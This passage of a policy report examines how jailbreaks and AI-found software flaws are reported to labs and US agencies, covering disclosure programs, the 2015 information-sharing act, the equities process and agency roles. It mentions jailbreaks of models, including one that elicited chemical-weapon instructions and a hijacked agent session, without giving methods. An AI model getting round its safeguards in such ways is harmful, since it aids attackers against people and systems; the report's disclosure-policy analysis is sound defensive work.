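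Nobody could have filled in this table properly on June 12, because the public comparison with other models came later. The correct score for capability gain that morning would have been "unknown", but Anthropic's scale has no such level. Officials who must decide within hours will often be in this position. They need to know how long a proper test will take and what the lab can switch off in the meantime.

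The public descriptions of the jailbreak also didn't explain what an attacker would gain from it. CNAS quotes Anthropic on its breadth ("a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak") and the administration on the credibility of its source (a "highly credible trusted partner").

### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

If another Amazon researcher finds a jailbreak of an Anthropic model in December 2026, the obvious first step is to tell Anthropic, as Amazon reportedly did in June. A large business partner will know whom to call, but most outsiders won't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even they have had to contact people they knew on the right teams to get attention.

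Anthropic also takes reports through HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security problems. Anyone can submit a suspected cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 there. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports or require a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other labs.

Anthropic is much stricter about jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted into a program, and they may not reveal jailbreaks outside it without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programs to the pressure on Anthropic after the export controls. Biology may also deserve more secrecy, because a published answer about a weapon stays dangerous after the lab blocks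 the jailbreak. That justifies hiding the answer, but not a permanent ban on saying the jailbreak existed.

Other labs offered less when the two authors compared them in August:

| Lab | Where a jailbreak report could go | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Open HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and a closed program for weapons | NDA for the weapons program |
| OpenAI | Reward program for weapons-related jailbreaks | Researchers must be accepted, and an NDA covers all findings |
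| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside its products | No way to describe the technique, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | A safety email address | No guaranteed reply |

OpenAI's NDA covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so a researcher who finds a jailbreak that also works on Claude may not be allowed to warn Anthropic. Google argues that a disclosure program is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several fields. SpaceXAI's reporting address may not be much use. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

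The authors have personal reasons to be frustrated with the labs, and Gleave's organization, which tests models for many of them, might benefit if outside testers had a larger role. But most of the comparison concerns published program rules, which readers can check.

Amazon's researcher could also use the Frontier Model Forum, because Amazon and Anthropic both belong to it. The Forum's testimony to Congress lists the other members as Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers weaknesses in models (including jailbreaks), threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and dangerous new abilities.

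The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members have used the agreement to exchange whole collections of jailbreaks. This is probably the quickest way to warn several labs about a shared weakness. The Forum says its procedures protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. But outsiders can't tell how often or how quickly members share jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want those figures published. In February, the Forum was still planning a trial with companies outside its membership, and sharing with governments was a goal for later.

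It is less clear how to report a jailbreak to the government. CNAS proposed in June that CAISI and NSA set up a permanent process to receive jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other labs' models and tell the agencies that need to know. There is little public evidence that CAISI accepts jailbreak reports from outsiders, though it would be a natural place to send them, since it is industry's main contact in the government and has already tested Fable 5's safeguards. Public descriptions of Gold Eagle are about software flaws, and it's unclear whether its staff would accept a jailbreak or know how to handle one.

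In July, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that might connect jailbreak reports to the established system. It sends reports of flaws in AI systems to CERT/CC, which already works closely with CISA, so a jailbreak reported this way might reach the agency without anyone calling a cabinet secretary. The project is at an early stage, and it will work only if labs respond to the reports.

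For now, Amazon's researcher would do best to send Anthropic a written report and ask permission to share it through the Forum. If the jailbreak looked dangerous, the researcher could send CAISI the same report on the same day. CAISI might not have a formal process for handling such reports, but its staff could at least try to reproduce the result.

### What labs promise to tell the government

Anthropic's June 30 commitment to report significant jailbreaks is the clearest public promise. Anthropic also offered government testers early access, which could let them find some jailbreaks before the public can. Quartz (2026) describes this access as covering future models that are much more capable.

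It is unclear how quickly Anthropic has to report a jailbreak, or which ones count as significant. The CJS scale could set the threshold for significance. Anthropic could promise, for example, to report anything rated CJS-2 or higher within a day and to send a monthly summary of the rest. If the deadline started when Anthropic received a report, instead of when it finished scoring the jailbreak, a slow assessment would not delay the warning.

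OpenAI was in daily contact with officials before it released GPT-5.6. The officials may have learned more this way than from a formal notice, but daily contact isn't a standing promise to report jailbreaks. There is little public evidence of such a promise from Google, Meta or SpaceXAI either. OpenAI's NDA restricts researchers, but OpenAI could still choose to tell an agency what they found.

Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a lab might voluntarily brief an agency on early results from its own testing, in exchanges that can be informal and continuous. Frontier Model Forum slides published by NIST distinguish this sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority within a fixed period after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's promise falls between the two, because it is voluntary but commits the company to reporting even when the news is embarrassing.

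The distinction matters for jailbreaks because they are often found before they cause harm. Amazon's researchers found a weakness, and no public evidence shows that a criminal used it. If a lab reports only incidents, the government may not hear about a jailbreak until after the damage is done, but if the lab reports every odd answer, officials could miss the few reports that matter.

### Who should do the grading

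A lab knows its own model best, and it can compare a jailbreak's output with other models' within days, as Anthropic did. But it also has strong reasons to give the jailbreak a low severity score. Labs like to advertise that their safeguards withstood outside testing, so a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a written record of a danger could help people who sue the lab, which gives the lab a reason not to acknowledge a report at all.

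Anthropic's scale limits this problem but doesn't remove it. Publishing the criteria lets an outside expert check a score, and the ban on lowering the provisional level also helps. But the assessment ends if the lab scores capability gain as zero, and the lab can influence that score by choosing the other models and the tasks used for comparison.

In June, the government acted without an agreed score, and its order cut off many users unconnected to the original concern. No public evidence shows that Fable 5's jailbreak hurt anyone. On the evidence so far, hasty government action has done more damage than lenient grading by a lab.

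One bad case could change that. A lab might give a low score to a jailbreak that lets criminals attack hospitals, and the technique could have spread widely by the time officials learned of it. So agencies shouldn't take June as a reason to wait for the lab's rating.

Both problems would shrink if the lab scored the jailbreak first and someone else checked the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a lab overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, which would appear in published statistics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to grade reports and notify every affected lab and the relevant agencies at the same time. CNAS would have CAISI and NSA do the assessment, since their staff could see classified information about who might use a jailbreak.

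CAISI could start checking labs' jailbreak reports before anyone builds a clearinghouse. A lab would send it the report, a provisional score and the comparisons behind that score, and CAISI would try the technique on fresh code. An agency that wanted to restrict the model before CAISI had finished could ask for a short pause limited to the affected feature. CAISI would need enough staff to do this within a few days, and computing power that didn't come from the lab it was checking.

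A score might not have prevented the June order, because some officials already wanted export controls before Amazon called. But a score would have made it harder to justify including Mythos 5, because the jailbreak gave that model's approved users almost no added capability, no matter who scored it.

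## Legal protection for sharing, and what agencies may do with a finding

Before a company tells an agency about a flaw or a jailbreak, it usually wants to know whether someone could sue over the report or a regulator could use it against the company. The main federal law on this is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers software flaws well, though its coverage of jailbreaks is less clear. The law also limits what agencies may do with the reports they receive, but intelligence agencies may do more with them than those limits suggest.

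### What the 2015 act protects

The act applies to two kinds of information, cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat to a computer system. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), this includes a software flaw, a way of exploiting one, and a method of defeating a "security control". A defensive measure, such as a patch, is applied to a system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat. Measures that damage or break into other people's systems don't qualify, so the act doesn't protect a company that hacks back at its attackers.

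The act covers only information that is "necessary". A company can share the lines of code that contain a flaw and a file that triggers it, but the act doesn't clearly cover the rest of a customer's source code.

The U.S. Code's liability section requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the act's rules. This protects a company from being sued for sending the report, but a customer could still sue a software maker over a defective product.

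Competitors may also exchange indicators, and help each other deal with threats, without breaking antitrust law. They can't use those exchanges to fix prices or divide up a market. If jailbreaks count as indicators, this protection would be useful to members of the Frontier Model Forum, who are rivals and send each other collections of jailbreaks.

The act exempts reports held by the government from federal and state public-records requests, and agencies have no discretion to release them in response. Sharing a report doesn't waive trade secret protection. Prosecutors may still have to disclose a report in a criminal case.

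Regulators can't use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them. But a regulator with specific authority over cybersecurity may use indicators to inform new rules. A bank regulator that noticed a pattern across many reports could therefore write a stricter patching rule, but it could not punish a bank for lawful conduct that the bank's own report had revealed. This partly addresses the lawyer's warning that Gold Eagle reports might be used against the banks that send them.

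Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, the company sharing indicators also has to protect them from unauthorized access. Before sharing an indicator, it must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, or use software that does so. Because this duty covers only what the company knows to be personal, a company that shares such information by honest mistake shouldn't lose the act's protection.

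### A software flaw and a jailbreak under the act

The act clearly covers the hypothetical flaw in the file-unpacking library. It defines a vulnerability as an attribute of software that could help an attacker defeat a security control, and the library's failure to check a length meets that definition. The patch qualifies as a defensive measure.

It is less clear whether the act covers false reports, and AI produces many of them. A report of a flaw that doesn't exist describes no vulnerability, so a company that submits 3,000 unchecked findings can't be sure the act covers them all. The law allows for some error, because it requires agencies to have procedures for telling senders when a submission turns out not to be an indicator, but checking findings first is still safer.

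A jailbreak is an indicator only if a model's safeguards are security controls, which the law defines as controls that protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system against unauthorized efforts. A classifier that stops Fable from writing an exploit protects the information systems of the exploit's possible victims. The definition isn't limited to the lab's own systems, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that a jailbreak that gets hacking help from the model qualifies as an indicator. An opponent would reply that the model itself still works as designed and that the user had permission to talk to it.

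The law's definition of "cybersecurity threat" also excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Jailbreaking a chatbot usually violates its terms, so a jailbreak alone may fall under this exclusion. The exclusion no longer applies if the user goes on to attack a hospital, but researchers want to report jailbreaks before that happens. However, the definitions of a vulnerability and a security control don't contain the exclusion, which supports the argument that the law covers sharing jailbreak findings.

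| | Flaw in a library | Jailbreak for hacking help | Jailbreak for help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threat indicator? | Yes | Arguably | Probably not, because the safeguard protects people and not computers |
| Is the fix a defensive measure? | Yes | Arguably | Probably not |
| Personal data to remove | Usually little | Possibly a lot, if the report includes real users' conversations | Same as for hacking help |

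Other attacks on AI systems are easier to classify. When CAISI's testers took over a user's ChatGPT Agent session, they defeated a control protecting that user's data, so a report of the technique would fit the act as well as a report of any software flaw.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. He would still "absolutely" update them, for example to include distillation attacks, which copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

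### Sending it through the right channel

To keep its protection from lawsuits, a company that sends an indicator to the government electronically must generally use a process at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. Exceptions cover follow-up conversations about an earlier report and a regulated company's reports to its own regulator about a threat.

This creates a problem for Gold Eagle because Treasury houses it. The president can designate a second agency to receive indicators, but must first explain the choice to Congress and wait at least 30 days. There is little public evidence that the president has done this for Treasury. Participants are probably protected if Gold Eagle's reports enter through a DHS system that CISA runs, but the protection is doubtful if they enter through a separate Treasury system. Participants should ask for a written answer on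 this before they submit anything.

The law bars the Department of War, including NSA, from being the second agency. Congress wanted a civilian agency to receive the reports, but DHS must automatically pass real-time reports to a group of agencies that includes the Department of War and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A company that uses the protected channel therefore can't inform only civilian defenders.

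Amazon's chief executive reported his researchers' jailbreak by phone. The DHS rule lists email, web forms and automated systems, so it's unclear whether a call qualifies for protection. The act might have been more useful to Anthropic than to Amazon. If Amazon's report was an indicator shared under the act, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce broke the act's limit on regulatory use by restricting a lawful product because of the report. Commerce could have replied that a jailbreak isn't an indicator, or that it acted to protect computer systems, which the act permits.

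### Whether the act is still in force

Congress kept the act from lapsing on September 30, 2026, by extending it to December 11 in a stopgap spending measure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On December 8, House members introduced another stopgap bill, which would fund the government through March 19 and extend the act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Without further action by Congress, companies' protection under the act would end on December 11.

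The act's original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. Since then Congress has renewed it only for short periods, and it has lapsed several times. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants to add a ban on federal officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has accused him of confusing the act with CISA, the agency that shares its initials and that Paul criticizes for its past work on online content.

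Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the act through fiscal 2035, one of which would also have protected companies for sharing during a lapse in 2025. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to attach an extension of that length to the annual defense bill, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The standoff continued in November, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Prospects may improve in 2027, when Democrats take over the Senate and Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored one of Peters's bills, is expected to lead the committee.

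A short lapse may do less damage than industry campaigners suggest. Daniel has not seen "too much change" in sharing since the long-term authority ended, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. But his members already knew and trusted each other, while Gold Eagle needs companies that have never shared this kind of information, which are the most likely to wait for a stable law.

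If the act expires, its protections continue for information that companies have already shared, but companies would have to rely on other laws for new reports during the lapse. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 has no expiry date and restricts the public release of shared information and its use by regulators and in civil lawsuits. But it covers only information about the security of critical infrastructure, and the sender has to request protection in writing. A flaw in a bank's payment system would probably qualify, but it would be much harder to show that a jailbreak does.

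### What contracts add

For companies that are unsure whether the 2015 act covers their part in Gold Eagle, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests looking to the contract terms of participation or to other government policies. A contract could cover matters that the act leaves open, for example by naming the officials who may see an unpatched flaw, setting a date for deleting the technical details, or banning any offensive use. The government has not made Gold Eagle's terms widely known, so outsiders can't tell which of these protections they include.

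Contracts can also restrict sharing. According to the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* (2015), the act doesn't override any contract or terms of service. Suppose a cloud provider promises to keep its test results confidential, then finds a jailbreak in a lab's model. If the provider sends the finding to DHS, the lab might sue for breach of contract, and the provider would answer that the act requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over protected sharing. Since each side could cite a provision of the act, the provider would do better to negotiate an exception to the confidentiality promise beforehand.

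Amazon and Anthropic have not published the terms of Amazon's testing. A sensible exception would let either company send a serious finding to a named agency, as long as the other company got the same report at the same time. OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement for researchers could use a similar exception.

Customers' data need more care. Suppose a hospital's security analyst asks Fable about a flaw in the hospital's own software, a classifier flags the request, and an AWS employee reads it. The act might let AWS share a description of the flaw with the government after removing personal data, but its contract with the hospital would still apply. The rest of the conversation is also protected by the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which probably covers many stored prompts. It generally stops companies that store the public's communications from voluntarily giving the contents to the government,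 except with consent or in an emergency. AWS should therefore call the hospital first, and usually nobody else would need to contact it.

If the customer is a federal agency, the cloud provider's contract and the agency's reporting rules determine whom the provider tells. These rules also cover the incident reports that FedRAMP requires, because the 2015 act does not change other reporting duties.

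Private companies that receive an indicator must respect any lawful restriction the sender puts on it. The act contains no matching rule for federal agencies. A lab can mark a report as proprietary, but it needs a separate agreement if it wants an agency to use the report only for defense.

### What an agency may do with an unpatched flaw

Agencies may use information shared under the act only to protect computer systems, identify threats and flaws, respond to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, protect children, or investigate certain crimes, including fraud and espionage. These purposes do not include hacking foreign governments to read their email.

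The limit is weaker than it looks. Under a separate provision, the act does not affect "authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities." Some of the listed purposes could also cover hacking. For example, NSA might break into a foreign group's server to identify the source of an attack or stop a specific terrorist plot.

The act's restrictions also apply only to information that agencies receive under it. If NSA finds the same flaw itou or learns of it from another source, the restrictions don't apply. AI makes such duplicate findings much more likely, because several organizations can run similar models on the same code.

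### The vulnerabilities equities process

For flaws outside the act, the main check is the vulnerabilities equities process, through which the government decides whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for intelligence, military or police use. "Equities" here means agencies' competing interests. The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017.

An agency that discovers a previously unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat run by NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. Other agencies have about five business days to agree or object. If they can't settle a disagreement in talks, an interagency board decides. A White House official chairs the board, and its members include the intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security.

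The board weighs how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year. The charter also allows compromises, such as publishing advice on protection without revealing the flaw, or telling allied governments about it through classified channels.

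Most flaws that companies submit probably fall outside this review. The charter applies to flaws that are new to the government and not publicly known, and it treats a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it. If a lab has already told the library's maintainers, the board has nothing to decide. If the lab sends the flaw to Gold Eagle first, the charter's exception for researchers' findings intended for rapid disclosure would probably apply.

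The charter has a gap that matters more now than it did in 2017. It counts a flaw that maintainers know about but haven't fixed as publicly known, even though the public hasn't heard of it and attackers could still use it. By November 2026, maintainers knew about thousands of unfixed flaws from Anthropic's scans. An agency with a list of these flaws would not need the board's permission to exploit them. For flaws that companies had shared under the 2015 act, the list of permitted uses would be the main legal limit, and that limit expires, at least for new reports, whenever Congress lets the act lapse.

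Flaws that agencies find with commercial models are a simpler case, because the charter makes no exception based on the tool used. If NSA uses Mythos to find an unknown flaw in a commercial product, it should submit the flaw in the usual way. When CISA scans government code, it normally wants the flaws fixed quickly, so it has little to ask the board. But if it found a flaw in a commercial library used by that code and wanted to tell the maintainers at once, it would probably have to rely on the exception for rapid disclosure.

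The charter also exempts flaws covered by agreements with partners from the normal review. The agency records these internally and reports them to the board's chair. A lab that insists on strict secrecy when it shares a flaw with NSA could therefore unintentionally keep the flaw out of that review. To avoid this, the lab's agreement should state that the vendor will be told.

The process is also hard to scale. According to an unclassified report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the government disclosed 39 flaws through it in 2023, including 10 that it had first considered in earlier years. A board that debates cases one at a time can't review thousands. It could disclose whole groups of flaws by default and debate only the few that an agency asks to keep secret.

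### The dispute over NSA's double role

Supporters of keeping some flaws secret point out that NSA needs ways into foreign systems to warn of attacks and support the military. If the United States discloses a flaw, its adversaries will still have others. NSA's defenders also learn from colleagues who attack systems, and the two groups might cooperate less if they were in separate agencies.

Critics answer that a flaw in widely used software endangers Americans too. NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning Microsoft in 2017, after someone had stolen the NSA tool that exploited it. Criminals and foreign governments then used the tool in attacks that shut down hospitals and businesses around the world. Critics also object that NSA runs the secretariat for the process even though it has the most to lose from disclosure.

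AI mostly strengthens the critics' case. Keeping a flaw secret is safest when nobody else is likely to find it, and that is harder to assume when other organizations can run the same model on the same code. Even NSA's own search could leave a record with the lab or cloud provider that hosts the model. On the other hand, an agency that can find flaws easily has less reason to hold on to any particular one, so NSA could disclose more of them and lose little.

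If a lab suspects that an agency will turn its report into a hacking tool, it may tell only the vendor. The government wants companies to send flaws to Gold Eagle voluntarily, and a public promise that no agency will use a submitted flaw offensively, patched or not, would help. Intelligence officials would give up some chances to use flaws, but they would probably never have heard of many of them if companies hadn't reported them.

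### The cryptography weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. No single owner can patch them, so everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace those methods, which takes years in a large organization.

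The labs reported the weaknesses to the US government before telling the public, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods or named the algorithms. They say they reported promptly, but outsiders can't check this because the labs are also withholding the exact dates of discovery.

The public learned about the problem in pieces:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
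| November 30 | Anthropic describes a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers |
| December 2 | NSA urges operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to those newer standards immediately, citing private reports from AI companies |
| December 3 | Britain's cybersecurity agency confirms a separate discovery about algorithms already in use |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI announce that they made the discovery |

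The first two events were easy to confuse. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked NSA's warning to Anthropic's research on the newer standards, but the labs later said the research was unrelated. NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office had already said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply.

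Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid, but he would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). When allied agencies share sensitive findings, the country that supplied the information often controls what the others may reveal. Whitehouse's confirmation was still useful because it meant a second government with its own experts had vouched for the finding. It's unclear which other allies the United States told.

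The handling closely matches the compromises in the equities charter, since the government published protective advice, kept the details secret and briefed an ally. The government has not said whether the board reviewed the finding. Under the charter, flaws in NSA-approved cryptography go to NSA, which then submits them to the board. NSA would also gain the most from reading other countries' encrypted messages. Its public call to replace the weak cryptography is good evidence that it put defense first here, though keeping the details secret could also preserve some intelligence value for a while. There is no public evidence that NSA has used the weaknesses.

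Secrecy was easier to justify than it would be for an ordinary flaw because a remedy already existed. Organizations can move to the newer standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, while publishing the method would help attackers long before most systems had changed. Delaying the move is still harmful even if nobody can use the weaknesses today, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, and new encryption won't protect the messages they have already copied.

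But defenders can't plan well if they don't know which systems are most exposed. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and couldn't share all the details, but told readers to assume the problem affected anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, two very common methods (Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). A small hospital that happened to see his post got more specific advice than the official statements offered. If officials were content for people to act on that assumption, they could have said so on the first day and made clear that Anthropic's other research was separate.

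The secret may also get out before the repairs are finished. The two labs plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but federal agencies have until 2030. Two companies have already found the weaknesses independently, and the labs warn that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. Officials should therefore decide when to name the algorithms based on how soon a rival is likely to find the weaknesses, even if many organizations are still replacing their encryption. By December 5, the labs and the government had not announced a date for naming the algorithms.

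## Which agency coordinates, and CISA's place

No single agency handles security findings about AI, and the White House office that is supposed to coordinate the agencies lost its director in November. In June, Amazon's chief executive took his company's jailbreak to the Treasury secretary, and CISA had no known part in the case. In December, NSA issued the first public warning about weak cryptography, with CISA in only a supporting role.

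### Who is responsible for what

Executive Order 14409 sets out most of the division of work among agencies. The rest comes from older laws and a task force that President Trump announced in October.

| Body | Main job | What a company would bring to it |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Running Gold Eagle | Large batches of software flaws |
| NSA | Deciding which models are covered frontier models, and protecting classified systems | A powerful model before release, or a threat to military or intelligence systems |
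| CAISI, in Commerce | Testing models and their safeguards | A model to test, or possibly a jailbreak |
| CISA, in Homeland Security | Defending civilian federal networks and coordinating disclosure | A flaw that affects many vendors or critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Director, in the White House | Coordinating cybersecurity policy | A problem that several agencies have to handle together |
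| Super Intelligence Force, in the White House | Coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators | Policy questions, and progress on the White House Accord |

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists which offices work on each of the order's tasks. CISA alone is in charge of the directives for civilian networks, and it shares the work on the clearinghouse, the search for grant money and the testing framework.

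The Super Intelligence Force is the newest body. Trump announced it on October 4, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

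The group adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI's rapid development (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It ends in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, members asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to report on three risk areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. David Sacks, who defended the June export controls, co-chairs that council, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

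Sean Cairncross left as National Cyber Director in November, and the president first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director. Four days later he decided to nominate her for the permanent post. A nominee can't also hold the job on an acting basis, so Clayton took on the acting role as well (Starks, 2026, *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*).

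One official therefore oversees the intelligence agencies, helps lead the AI task force and coordinates national cyber defense. This could speed up decisions when agencies disagree. But a company that tells the National Cyber Director about an unpatched flaw is now also telling the head of US intelligence, whose agencies might want to exploit it.

The arrangement may not last long. Sabin (2026) reports in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* that, according to a senior official, Clayton intends to serve only until the Senate confirms Davies. Davies would bring more cybersecurity experience than Cairncross, who had no formal background in the field when Trump nominated him. However, Anthropic may be wary of her because the Pentagon office she led until November ordered the removal of the company's products in March.

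### One urgent finding, several places to send it

Suppose a lab learns that a customer has jailbroken its model and used it to find an unpatched flaw in the controllers that run pumps at water utilities. The lab can suspend the customer and block the jailbreak technique, but it can't fix the controllers.

The manufacturer needs the details first. CISA is the obvious agency to tell about the flaw, because it coordinates disclosure and works with utilities. CAISI would be interested in the jailbreak. The lab should call the FBI if the customer looks like a criminal, and NSA would also want to know if the customer looks like a foreign spy. Gold Eagle may already have a report of the same flaw. White House officials would expect a call before reporters heard about the incident.

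The agency a lab reports to affects the lab's legal protection and how the government responds. A written report through the Department of Homeland Security gives the lab the clearest protection from lawsuits, as long as the 2015 information-sharing act is in force. A call to a cabinet secretary may bring faster action, as Amazon's did, but the legal protection is doubtful and the action may be drastic. CAISI has the right expertise, but it belongs to the department that imposed the June export controls, so a lab might hesitate to report problems to it.

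The lab would probably do best to send one written report to the manufacturer and CISA, send CAISI the part about the jailbreak the same night, and phone other agencies only if they need to act. It would still have to trust the agencies to share the report with each other.

An industry source told Axios that CISA's staff cuts and uncertain future had made it harder for companies to know who should get their threat intelligence (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026).

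The president's AI Action Plan called for another place to share information, an information sharing and analysis center for AI, which the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office would set up. Industries such as banking already have these centers, where members exchange warnings about threats. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the new one would be the first devoted to a technology instead of an industry. It could make reporting easier if its staff passed each finding to the right agency, but otherwise companies would have one more place to consider when deciding where to report.

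### CISA's losses since January 2025

CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce between the beginning of 2025 and May 2026 through buyouts and budget cuts. Trump's next budget proposal would cut up to $707 million more and as many as 766 full-time jobs, about a quarter of the staff. Congress sets the final budget, so the actual cuts may be smaller.

The administration has since started to rebuild the agency. In May, CISA planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles. By September, it had about 250 prospective employees waiting for clearance, and acting director Nick Andersen was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). In November, Andersen said that roughly 400 candidates were going through hiring or clearance and that he planned to hire at least 600 more people.

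CISA could regain much of its former size if all of these candidates and planned hires join, but few of them will know the security teams at utilities and software companies that their predecessors dealt with for years. CISA had also not replaced its chief AI officer by May, and it got Mythos Preview weeks after NSA did.

CISA also lacks a permanent director. It had gone nearly 22 months without one when Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief at the software company Palantir (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). At his confirmation hearing, LoSapio avoided questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities (Geller, 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). Senators have placed holds on the nomination that could delay it until 2027. CISA supports him, citing his technical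 experience.

The agency lost partners as well as staff. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory panels, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyberattacks. The board's members had included officials from CISA and the FBI and specialists from companies such as Google. A memo invited the dismissed members to reapply, which suggested that the panels would continue, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. A working board could have examined the June jailbreak and the government's response to it.

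In 2025 the department also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had let companies and officials discuss threats in private. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration froze many of CISA's partnerships with infrastructure operators.

The department introduced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. It lets CISA quickly call meetings about a new threat and lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing infrastructure sectors. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, said it was still unclear whether ANCHOR-CI would work better than the old system, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

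### Absent from the task force

The task force's job, in Trump's words, is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA already does much of this work with infrastructure operators, but the administration has left it out of public discussions of the task force. Experts warned that the task force could have trouble working with operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

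On November 12, the task force discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). In September, CISA was already finalizing a regulation on incident reporting and setting up a new structure for coordinating with industry (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). If the two groups don't work together, operators could end up with two sets of rules for reporting the same attack.

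The administration does not appear to have publicly explained CISA's absence. A White House spokesperson described the administration's general approach to cybersecurity as "whole-of-government", which seems to include CISA. CISA's staff may also be helping the task force in private.

An unofficial explanation is that Trump distrusts the agency. A source familiar with his thinking told Axios that Trump associates CISA with its former director Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Two other sources said that CISA had played a secondary role in the response to Mythos even before the task force existed. Andersen joined early calls with technology companies, but one of the sources said he had little influence. The sources are anonymous, though their accounts fit the public record of budget cuts and late access.

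### Treasury or CISA

CISA had been the central agency for finding and warning about exploitable flaws. Under Executive Order 14409, it instead helps Treasury run the clearinghouse.

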